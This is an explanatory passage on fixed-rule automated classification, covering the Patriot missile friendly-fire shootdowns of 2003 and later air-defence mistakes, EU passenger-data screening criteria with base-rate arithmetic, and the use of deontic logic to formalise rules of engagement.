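During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Soldiers operating the missiles had about a minute to check a conclusion that their software had drawn from fixed criteria, whereas an analyst who doubts a rule about terrorist attacks can spend weeks checking it. The British inquiry published enough about the Tornado shootdown for outsiders to follow the reasoning almost step by step.

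A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a set of launchers and a control station. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the battery's computers calculate the altitude, speed and trajectory of each object on the radar. They use this data to classify the object as friendly or hostile and to distinguish between types of missile, then show the results as icons on a screen. In Iraq the batteries' main task was stopping short-range ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

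### The Tornado's last minutes

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were in the second, ZG710. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of an RAF board of inquiry's findings, reports that the pilot had just begun the descent when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing both men instantly.

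The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent the object an electronic identification request and received no reply. The crew then fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. According to the board, they had about one minute to decide. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the time from classification to destruction as three minutes, which presumably includes a repeated identification request and the missile's flight.

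### How silence became evidence

The board described Patriot's classification criteria in general terms. The following rule is a simplified reconstruction from that description, not the system's code:

missile-like-path(x) and no-friendly-reply(x) → hostile-missile(x)

In words, if an object flies like a missile and has not identified itself as friendly, it is a hostile missile. ZG710 met both conditions, since its descent matched the programmed criteria and the battery had received no reply. The conclusion was false because the rule was false, whereas in the convoy example the error came from a false fact.

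The weak point is the second condition. A friendly aircraft proves it is friendly by replying, and the rule treats anything that has not replied as not friendly. This is the closed-world assumption again, and it works only if every friendly aircraft can reply and every battery can recognise the reply.

With identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, a battery sends a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically returns the right code. Despite its name, IFF can only identify friends, because a Tornado with a broken transponder will fail to reply just as a missile will. The article on The Cove accurately describes the result of ZG710's challenge as "unknown", and PyReason would also have left open whether ZG710 was friendly. Patriot's criteria instead counted the missing reply towards classifying the aircraft as a missile.

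### A dead transponder and missing codes

The board named eight contributory factors, two of which concerned IFF. Coalition forces in Iraq used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the crew had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board concluded that ZG710's own IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that the cockpit might not have shown such a failure.

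The RAF had tried to catch faults like this. Ground crew checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator later checked that the switches were in the right position. An RAF unit equipped with Rapier missiles regularly challenged departing aircraft and logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any challenge during the mission. As with the empty damage log in the convoy example, the Rapier unit may have logged no fault only because nobody had checked.

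Procedures existed for returning with a broken IFF, but a crew could use them only if it knew the IFF was broken. The board listed misleading instructions for flying without IFF as another of its eight factors.

Mode 1 codes might have given the battery a second way to recognise the Tornado, and the board thought their absence made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled both modes, the codes would have made no difference. In an MIT thesis about the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) points out that the battery depended on a single means of identification, which failed.

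Other information could have corrected the mistake. Air traffic control had cleared ZG710 to land, it was following the published approach, and the other Tornado in the pair had a working transponder. In default logic, these facts could count as exceptions that block the conclusion "hostile missile". But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board therefore listed the battery's isolated operation as a factor, and judged that a crew with a better view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a reply.

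The board also criticised the planning of routes and airspace. The Tornado's crew followed the published speed and height for returning to base, but the planners had not considered where the Patriots were or where their missiles could reach. If they had, ZG710 might have taken a different route.

### Criteria for every missile in the world

The classification criteria were a factor because they were so broad. The Army stations Patriots in many countries, and the criteria in the computer covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The rule's first condition is a long list joined by "or": the object flies like missile A, or like missile B, and so on. Adding a missile to the list can only increase the number of friendly aircraft that match it. If the enemy doesn't have that missile, adding it brings more false positives and no protection. The board thought the criteria should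 have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The board also faulted the rules of engagement. They allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, but were not robust enough to stop the crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as one. In effect, permission to fire depended on the same doubtful premise as the classification, so the rules added little protection if the classification was wrong.

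Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged.

Suppose the software wrongly classifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, that makes about four false alarms. If the software also detects all nine real missiles, it raises about 13 alarms in total. A soldier told that the system was right about 99.99 per cent of friendly flights would probably not expect nearly a third of its alarms to be false.

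Alarms about anti-radiation missiles deserved even more suspicion. *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* (Los Angeles Times, April 2003) reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Aircraft normally launch these missiles, so almost any such alarm was likely to be false. The crew that fired on ZG710 could not have known on the war's third or fourth day that Iraq's air force would stay on the ground, but their commanders could have tightened the criteria as evidence accumulated.

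### An F-16 fires back, and a second loss

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf. The F-16's pilot fired first and disabled the battery with an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. Nobody was hurt. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot had done the right thing and may have thought the radar was Iraqi. If so, the pilot also mistook a friend for an enemy on limited evidence.

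In early April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft it shot down as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. ZG710 was the one classified as an anti-radiation missile, so Patriot must have classified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile.

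Much less is public about this loss than about the Tornado. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its summary, there was often too little data to determine exactly what failed. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that Patriot batteries close together may have picked up each other's radar signals and generated false targets, which the computers then matched with real aircraft nearby. John Pike, who ran a defence think tank, said the Army had never trained to use so many batteries so close together.

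This explanation isn't needed for the Tornado shootdown, since the RAF board found that the aircraft's flight path met the criteria anyway. It is more plausible for White's aircraft, because a jet in normal flight has little in common with a ballistic missile. If Postol is right, the fault was in the observations, and a better classification rule would not have prevented the error. But neither the Army nor the manufacturer, Raytheon, confirmed the hypothesis, and Postol did not have the classified evidence.

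### Trained to trust the screen

A Patriot crew decided to fire on ZG710, so the software was formally a decision support system, but the crew was poorly placed to disagree with it.

The Ministry of Defence summary describes crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not the specific threats from Iraq or how to spot false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The software could have withdrawn its classification, as with any default conclusion, but the crew fired before the new information arrived.

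The US Army's own assessment was harsher about the training, according to the article on The Cove. It found that crews had practised rote drills and had not gained the expertise they needed. When operators are poorly trained, a highly automated system can become fully automatic in practice, even though a person still gives the order. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory also blamed crew turnover. Expertise on Patriot takes several years to develop, and the Army's normal postings moved people on too soon.

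Adding a second operator does not necessarily help. A Raytheon vice president, Tim Carey, told the Los Angeles Times that during heavy fighting both operators have the same display and work together to confirm targets. The second operator might notice that the first has misread a symbol, but if the software has chosen the wrong symbol, both see the same mistake.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite reasons to doubt it. The term describes the training better than it describes this crew, who had almost nothing to go on except a missile symbol and a missing reply. Their screen did not show the wider picture that could have given them a reason for doubt, so even a careful person with no particular faith in computers might have fired.

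Accident reports are also a poor way to measure the bias. When a crew correctly ignores a false alarm, there is no accident to investigate, so nobody can tell from these cases how often crews overruled Patriot. An experiment could measure the bias by giving two groups of trained crews the same simulated tracks, one group with the software's classifications, some of them deliberately wrong, and the other without. It would have to count both the friendly aircraft each group shot down and the missiles it let through, because otherwise a group that never fired would get a perfect score.

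### More control for the operators

The RAF's chief reviewer recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. This check would have addressed the problem with the Rapier unit's log, because an aircraft would pass only if it replied. The reviewer also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every way the IFF could fail. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations, along with others on airspace planning and coordination between air and ground forces.

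The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls on the American side. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. Patriot batteries also lacked good links to other systems, such as the AWACS radar aircraft that tracked friendly flights. Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing more data, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

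Raytheon's spokesman stressed to MIT Technology Review that two of the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot, and left the details of any changes to the Army. In 2005 the Army said it was already changing hardware, software and tactics. It did not describe the changes, so it is hard to tell from its statement whether it had narrowed the missile criteria or given crews a more useful display.

Giving operators more control does not help much if their information is wrong. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s from its own carrier group over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles. Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), based on the Navy's investigation, reports that the first missile hit its target and the second missed. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Both airmen in the first jet ejected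 and survived. After the initial report, the officer on watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

The cruiser's system for sharing data with other units had shown significant problems early in the deployment, according to Recently Heard's *Navy Warship Fired On US Fighter Jets Mistaken For Enemy Missiles*. But the investigators judged that the decisions to shoot were wrong given the information available to the captain. The RAF board, by contrast, found no fault with the Patriot crew, as McCarthy notes, though that does not settle who was legally responsible. The investigators' judgment suggests that the Gettysburg's crew needed help using the evidence they had, as well as more evidence.

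### When the missile is real

The best argument for having Patriot crews trust the system and fire quickly is that waiting can also kill people. A real anti-radiation missile could reach the battery while its crew were still looking for a transponder signal. If the missile destroyed the radar, the troops the battery protected would also be exposed to ballistic missiles.

Patriot's record against Iraqi missiles supports this argument. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

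There was good reason to be sceptical of such claims, because the Army said after the 1991 Gulf War that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scud missiles, but a congressional study found good evidence for four at most. The 2003 figures are more credible because enough other sensors observed eight of the nine engagements. Joseph Cirincione, who led the congressional study, proposed that the Army should have stood Patriot down after the first friendly aircraft was lost. The 2003 figures matter here because standing Patriot down might have saved White, but would also have left troops without its protection against any later missiles.

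Simple arithmetic shows why a crew might be right to fire at something that is probably friendly. Suppose that waiting costs ten lives if the target is a real missile, and that firing costs two lives if it is a friendly jet. Let p be the probability that it is a missile, and assume that firing always destroys the target. Then waiting costs an average of 10p lives and firing costs 2(1 − p), so firing is better whenever:

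10p > 2(1 − p), or p > 1/6

At p = 0.25, the target is three times as likely to be a friend as a missile, yet firing still causes fewer deaths on average (1.5, against 2.5 from waiting). At p = 0.01, waiting causes fewer (0.1, against 1.98 from firing). The right procedure therefore depends heavily on how common real missiles are in a particular war, which a single set of worldwide criteria cannot reflect.

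The need for speed also does not justify most of what went wrong with ZG710. Tighter criteria, loaded codes, a data link and a working cockpit warning would not have slowed the Patriot crew's response to a real missile. The only remedy with a real trade-off is delaying fire so the system can reclassify the target. That would make sense where enemy missiles are rare and friendly flights are common, as in 2003, but would be much more dangerous during a mass attack.

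### The F-15s over Kuwait

Kuwait faced such an attack in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on the morning of 2 March, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived.

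The phrase "air defences" suggested a ground-based weapon, and many people suspected Patriot. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (5 March 2026) treated this as the consensus. But on 3 March the Wall Street Journal had reported, citing people familiar with the inquiry's early findings, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (10 March 2026) added that investigators were still checking whether ground-based systems had been involved.

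The damage also pointed to a fighter as the attacker. Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion* reports the view of Tyler Rogoway, editor of the defence website The War Zone, that a video of one falling jet did not show the damage a heavy Patriot missile usually causes. No one died in the three losses, which suggested that smaller warheads had hit the rear of each aircraft.

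Later reports supported the Journal's account. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) attributed all three losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, though US Central Command declined to comment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the cause only as friendly fire. A fighter is the best-supported explanation, but the official public account does not identify the weapon or explain the mistake.

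That makes the incident poor evidence about automated classification, despite the headline in New Lines Magazine. The magazine usefully asked whether all three F-15s had failed to identify themselves or the fault was at the receiving end. If each transponder had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a million. A shared cause, such as wrong codes, or a mistake by the side that fired is much more likely. But nobody has published evidence showing which it was, or whether the Kuwaiti pilot was relying on any automated advice.

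The war may since have produced another case. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 crashed over the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot survived. La Jornada's *EE.UU. investiga si derribó su propio caza F-16 cerca de Irán* reports that investigators' main hypotheses include a second US F-16 locking onto the first by mistake while aiming at an Iranian cruise missile. Investigators have not ruled out Iranian fire or a mechanical failure, according to IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026). An unnamed US official said near-misses between friendly forces were common in the strait because aircraft have to fly close to the drones and missiles they are trying to stop.

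## Fixed criteria for screening air passengers in the European Union

European officials who screen air passengers usually have a day or more to question the result of a fixed rule, whereas a Patriot crew had about a minute. The law also requires the officials to check every match before anyone acts on it. But they screen so many travellers that even a rule with a low error rate flags thousands of innocent people.

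The legal basis for this screening is a 2016 EU directive on passenger name records (PNR), the data an airline stores about a booking, such as names, route, dates, contact details, payment method and luggage. Passengers supply much of this data themselves and nobody verifies it, so any reasoning from it starts with doubtful premises.

### From a booking to a match

Every member state except Denmark, which has an opt-out, takes part through a Passenger Information Unit. Airlines send passenger data to this unit 24 to 48 hours before departure. The unit may use the data only against terrorism and listed serious crimes, such as drug trafficking, that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

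The unit's software compares each booking with police databases of wanted people and objects. It can also apply "pre-determined criteria", which are search rules that officials write in advance from past investigations and intelligence. These rules are supposed to find offenders the police do not already know about.

The actual criteria are secret, but the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive's first two years, lists some typical elements. They include a last-minute booking, payment in cash, a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay, and a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose.

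An invented criterion for finding drug couriers might combine four of these:

detour(x) and booked-late(x) and paid-cash(x) and too-much-luggage(x) → review(x)

In words, if a passenger takes an odd route, books less than three days ahead, pays cash and brings two large suitcases for a three-night stay, someone should review the booking.

Ana, another invented traveller, is flying to Brussels for her brother's funeral. The direct flights were full, she paid cash at the agency on her street, and her suitcases hold her brother's belongings. She meets all four conditions and the inference is valid, so the software flags her. The flag means only that a person should look at her booking, which is a reasonable conclusion, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Ana is a courier.

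An official opens the record and sees that Ana's mother and two small children are on the same booking. That makes smuggling less likely, so the official discards the match and Ana never hears of it. If she had been travelling alone, the official might have passed her details to customs, who could have searched her suitcases in Brussels.

The unit could add an exception for people travelling with children, which would turn the criterion into a default rule. But a gang that found out about the exception could start sending couriers with children.

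### Why "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the system, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court's *Judgment of the Court* (2022), delivered on 21 June, upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The judges described the system as continuous, untargeted and systematic surveillance of everyone who flies, and accepted it only as far as strictly necessary.

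The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The judges held that this excludes machine-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review.

They also argued that it may be impossible to find out why such a program matched a particular passenger. An official reviewing the match would then have nothing to check, and the passenger could not show a court that the match was discriminatory.

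These arguments cover different systems. A neural network that is trained on old bookings and then frozen arguably satisfies the word "pre-determined", because its criteria no longer change, but it remains opaque. A program that proposes readable rules, as the Maryland researchers' software did, avoids both problems if officials approve each rule before use. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, calls the passage ambiguous and suggests that it allows machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. That reading seems better, since the judges would have had little reason to discuss opacity if freezing the program were enough.

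### What reviewers owe and what passengers can contest

The Court of Justice made the system's legality depend heavily on human review. Officials must check each match individually, using clear and objective review criteria, and record what they did. They must look for discriminatory results as well as mistakes. They may pass a match on only if it supports a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. Police and customs must then prefer the official's finding to the software's, and may not base a decision that significantly affects someone on the automated match alone.

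The judges also required the criteria to cover exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. In Ana's case, that could mean including the children in the rule as an exonerating circumstance instead of relying on an official to notice them.

A passenger who faces such a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the actual criteria at this stage. If the passenger sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must also be able to examine them, except where state security is at risk.

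This compromise gives Ana something to contest if customs detain her, but much less if they only search her suitcases and she assumes they chose her at random. The directive also lets passengers claim compensation for damage, but they first have to know that a match caused it.

### What the official figures count

The European Commission published EU-wide rates for 2018 and 2019. The German government published actual numbers in two answers to questions from members of parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

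| | Flagged by software | Passed on after human review | Share of matches discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% | 81% |
| Germany, 2024 | 214,240 cases (0.14%) | 89,982 (0.06%) | 58% |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases (0.14%) | 100,406 (0.06%) | 59% |

The judges wrote that at least five out of six matches proved wrong in 2018 and 2019, which slightly overstates the share for 2019. Officials still rejected most matches, although people under time pressure often approve whatever software produces. Germany's unit has 100 staff, so each would review about 11 cases per working day if they did nothing else.

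Early results in Austria were far worse. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, cites an official reply covering 7.6 million records from early 2019 to mid-May that year. The software produced about 490 hits a day, and officials confirmed 51 matches in that period. This works out to roughly one confirmed match for every 700 to 1,000 hits, depending on whether processing began in February or March.

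A confirmed match means only that an official thought it was worth passing on, not that a criminal was caught. About three-quarters of the matches that Germany's unit passed on in 2025 concerned objects, such as stolen documents. Officers found the wanted person in 12,819 cases and made 1,556 arrests.

Those arrests are evidence that checking databases is useful, but they are almost no evidence about the criteria, because everyone arrested was already on a police wanted list. Criteria produced 4,615 of Germany's 247,042 cases in 2025, or less than 2 per cent. The government does not report how many of those 4,615 cases its officials confirmed, or how many led to an offender.

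The best public evidence for the criteria is a handful of examples that national authorities chose. In one, a criterion flagged a passenger as possibly heading for a terrorist training camp. Officials found that the passenger had made the trip many times while trying to hide the destination, and later confirmed links to a violent extremist organisation. The example shows that the criteria can work, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

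### Why most matches are wrong

Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 travellers are real targets. A test catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of everyone else:

- Real targets flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Innocent travellers flagged: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are real: 9.9 / 5,010 ≈ 0.002

About one flag in 500 is therefore correct. Innocent travellers outnumber targets by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones, although the test is good by most standards. Statisticians call the share of targets among all travellers the base rate.

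Catching all ten targets instead of 9.9 would barely change the result. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05 per cent would help much more, giving about one real target in 50 flags. Using the test only where targets are common would help even more. On routes with 1,000 drug couriers per million passengers, the original test would flag 990 couriers and about 5,000 innocent people, so one flag in six would be correct. This is a practical reason for the directive's requirement that criteria be targeted and specific, and it suggests that criteria will work better against smuggling than against terrorism.

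Human review also helps, but it has the same problem. If officials cleared 90 per cent of the innocent people in the original example and kept 90 per cent of the real targets, they would pass on about 500 innocent people and nine targets, so customs or police would still stop more than 50 innocent people for each target.

### Quiet Skies

The United States had a similar programme, Quiet Skies, with fewer published results. Until it ended in 2025, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used written rules to select travellers for extra screening and for observation by air marshals. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the programme aimed to identify "unknown or partially known" passengers who might pose a risk. The marshals had a checklist of behaviour to watch for, and The Points Guy, a travel site, reports that it included staring, touching one's face and going to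 the bathroom.

The TSA admitted to Congress that it had followed more than 5,000 travellers in under four months without finding a terrorist, according to Techdirt's *TSA Oversight Says Agency's Suspicionless Surveillance Program Is Worthless* (2020). If one in 500 travellers had been a terrorist, the group should have included about ten. Finding none suggests a rate below roughly one in 1,700, provided the air marshals following them would have recognised a terrorist. They might not have, since a terrorist can sit quietly through a flight like any other passenger.

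DHS OIG (2020), a report by the inspector general's office of the Department of Homeland Security, found that the TSA had not always followed its own guidance for the programme and had set no performance goals or measures, so the programme's managers could not say whether it worked. In fiscal years 2015 to 2019, the programme led to only one passenger being refused travel. The TSA accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

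A year earlier GAO, the audit office of Congress, had also found no comprehensive measure of whether the rules were effective. HSToday reports that officials had tried only one method, which was to count the Quiet Skies passengers who were later added to the government's watchlist. This is weak evidence, because being followed by air marshals may draw the attention that puts someone on the list. The count also means little unless it is compared with the number of similar travellers who were added without being followed.

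According to the Los Angeles Times (2020), civil rights groups accused the programme of singling out travellers by race or religion, and the TSA denied it. Written rules could have helped settle the dispute, but only if outsiders had been able to see both the rules and the list of people selected under them.

### Are fixed rules worth having?

The case for fixed rules is that people can read, test and challenge them. A data protection officer who sees "paid cash" in a draft can ask what evidence supports it. In many European units, these officers already help develop and review the criteria.

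Some units also test new criteria on old bookings before applying them to new ones. If Ana's rule would have flagged 40,000 people last year, the unit can narrow it before it affects any passengers. But this test can't show how many couriers the rule would have missed, because couriers who got through look like ordinary passengers in the old data.

The unit may understand a rule fully and still not know whether it finds offenders. To learn that, the unit must also hear what happened after it passed on a match. The European Commission found that police and customs in some countries gave little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and unfinished investigations.

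The most serious objection is that a rule can discriminate without mentioning race or religion. Suppose 20,000 of a million passengers belong to a minority whose members often buy tickets with cash from neighbourhood agencies. A rule that looks for such purchases flags 200 of them (1 per cent) and 980 of the other passengers (0.1 per cent). The minority then accounts for 2 per cent of passengers but 17 per cent of flags, even if all its members are innocent.

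The units' computers filter out data on race, religion and other sensitive matters. This prevents criteria based explicitly on those matters, but not criteria that use proxies such as payment method or route. The Commission nevertheless concluded that the filtering stopped anyone from basing criteria on them. The Court of Justice held that the ban covers indirect discrimination, so even a neutrally worded criterion must not put a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

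This ruling is right but hard to apply. To find out whether a rule flags one religious group more often, a unit would need to know passengers' religion, which the directive forbids it to process. An independent body could instead survey a sample of flagged and unflagged travellers who consent. Without such a check, officials have to guess which conditions are proxies.

Secrecy is the next difficulty. Germany's government will not publish the names of the airlines connected to its system, saying this could reveal the security services' capabilities. Passengers who ask to see the criteria can expect more resistance. In practice, only officials, supervisors and, if a case gets that far, judges can read the rules. That is still better than a system nobody can read, but it makes the supervisors' work more important than the passenger's right to complain. The exception for state security may also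 deny passengers the criteria in terrorism cases, where a false match has the worst consequences.

Officials have good reason to keep the criteria secret, because a courier who knew Ana's rule could avoid it by paying by card and booking a week earlier. Gangs can also learn about the rules by sending couriers with empty suitcases and noting who gets searched. Officials therefore have to keep changing the criteria, and the German figures suggest that they do. Of the 83 patterns in use on 13 October 2025, 66 had been running for less than a year, although the oldest dated from December 2021. Adding some random checks would make probing less useful, because a gang could not tell whether a search came from a rule or from chance.

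A self-learning system might adapt faster and find combinations that no official had thought of, but it would prevent meaningful review. With flags this unreliable, review matters more than that advantage. Units can still get part of the advantage by letting software suggest rules that people then test and approve.

### The law in practice by 2026

Member states have been slow to adjust to the judgment. Ireland's cabinet did not approve amendments to comply with it until March 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Government to track passenger flight data to help detect ‘suspicious travel patterns’* (2026). The amendments also extend data collection to flights within the EU, based on risk.

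Under the judgment, a state may screen all such flights only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and the screening must be limited in time and subject to independent review. Otherwise the state must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. Germany says it chooses flights by risk assessment, but by the end of 2025 it was processing every incoming route from the rest of the EU and 235 outgoing ones. The German government does not explain in its answer how this meets the Court's test.

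The judgment also limited how long states can keep the data. Germany automatically deleted about 586 million records in 2025 once they were six months old, and kept some 399,000 with the identifying details masked.

The Brussels Times' *EU expands Passenger Name Record data-sharing to Iceland and Switzerland* reports that agreements have entered into force allowing airlines to send those two countries passenger data for flights to and from the EU. The EU already had agreements with the United States, Australia, Norway, the United Kingdom and Canada, and expects one with South Korea.

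Two EU regulations that entered into force in January 2025 should improve the data. Airlines will have to send details from passengers' identity documents through a central EU router, and authorities can use those details to check the booking records. In June 2026 the router was still under construction. Once the router works, the checks should reduce mistaken matches caused by misspelled names or by people who booked but never boarded. They would make no difference to Ana, because everything in her booking was true.

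## Writing rules of engagement and the laws of war in logic

Rules of engagement determine whether soldiers may shoot. Software that applies these rules has to distinguish what people do from what they ought to do. An order not to fire remains in force after a patrol disobeys it, so a system that stores only facts about who fired cannot represent the order.

Deontic logic, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded in its modern form in 1951, adds operators for this purpose. If p stands for a statement such as "the patrol fires", then:

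- O p means that p is obligatory.
- P p means that p is permitted.
- F p means that p is forbidden.

The first operator is enough to define the other two. With ¬ for "not", F p is short for O ¬p, an obligation to refrain, and P p is short for ¬O ¬p, the absence of any such obligation. The standard system also has an axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted:

O p → P p

Without this axiom, a set of orders could require and forbid the same act, and the software would report no error.

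### Three orders for a patrol

Take an invented patrol that escorts an aid convoy under three orders:

1. Do not fire on a target within 200 metres of a hospital.
2. Fire on anyone who attacks the convoy.
3. If you do fire on a target near a hospital, report it by radio at once.

A first formalisation, or translation into logic, might be:

1. near → F fire
2. attack → O fire
3. near and fire → O report

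Even in this short translation, the translator has to decide whether a first-aid tent counts as a hospital and whether to measure the 200 metres from the building or from the edge of its grounds, because the first order doesn't specify either.

If a gunman attacks from open country, the second rule gives O fire, and the axiom adds P fire. If the gunman attacks from a house 150 metres from a hospital, the first rule gives F fire and the second still gives O fire. By the axiom, firing is then permitted and therefore not forbidden, which contradicts the first rule. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the software could also prove that the patrol must shell the hospital.

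Software can find this conflict before the patrol sets out. There are only four combinations of "near" and "attack", and the orders conflict in one of them. With 50 orders, nobody could check every combination by hand, so finding such conflicts may be the most useful thing deontic logic can do for the lawyers who draft rules of engagement. The lawyers would still have to decide which order should take priority.

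### A duty that follows a breach

The third order applies only to a patrol that has already broken the first. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out in 1963 that standard deontic logic handles such duties badly.

One might write the order as O(fire → report), meaning that the patrol must ensure that if it fires, it reports. But near a hospital the patrol must not fire, and when it doesn't fire, every statement of the form "if the patrol fires, then X" is trivially true. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so O(fire → X) holds for any X, including "the patrol hides what it did".

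The version in the list above puts the operator inside the rule, so the duty to report arises only once the patrol has fired. That works until it meets an order written the other way. Suppose a standing order says O(¬fire → ¬report), so that a patrol that holds its fire stays off the radio. If the patrol then fires near a hospital:

- Order 1 gives O ¬fire.
- O ¬fire and the standing order give O ¬report.
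- Order 3 gives O report, because the patrol has fired.

The patrol must now both report and not report. Moving the obligation operator inside the standing order removes the contradiction. But the software then cannot conclude that a patrol that plans to obey should prepare for radio silence, unless its input includes the fact that the patrol will hold its fire.

Many logicians prefer a two-place operator, O(q | p), which means that q is obligatory given p. It relies on a ranking of situations from better to worse. For a patrol, holding fire and staying off the radio is best, firing and reporting it is worse, and firing and hiding it is worse still. Once the patrol has fired, the best situation it can still reach is the one where it reports, so reporting is obligatory given that it has fired.

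### Exceptions and priorities

A default rule such as "fire on attackers unless they are near a hospital" can settle the conflict between the first two orders. The exception has its own exceptions, since under the Geneva Conventions a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it for attacks and ignore a warning. Drafters can nest one "unless" inside another, but keeping the rules separate and ranking them is usually clearer.

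Ranking doesn't help when no rule applies. Some systems then treat the act as permitted because nothing forbids it. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a safer design for police forces that need to check whether EU law lets them share data. If the applicable rules conflict, the software returns "contradictory" and records the conflict for an expert. If no rule fires, it returns "indecisive" and prompts the user for the facts most likely to settle the question. A system for rules of engagement needs the same two outcomes, though a patrol under fire has less time to supply facts than a police office does.

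Sometimes every option breaks a rule. Say the patrol's commander has three options, with these invented consequences:

| Option | Patients in danger | Convoy staff in danger | Delay (minutes) | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire a missile at the house | 20 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Drive on past the house | 0 | 8 | 5 | 85 |
| Turn back behind smoke | 0 | 2 | 120 | 140 |

The last column adds 10 points for each person in danger and one for each minute. Driving on has the lowest total, so the software would put six more people in danger to save 115 minutes. A higher weight for people would change the answer here, but a long enough delay would still outweigh the danger to them. An absolute rule against endangering anyone also fails, because all three options break it.

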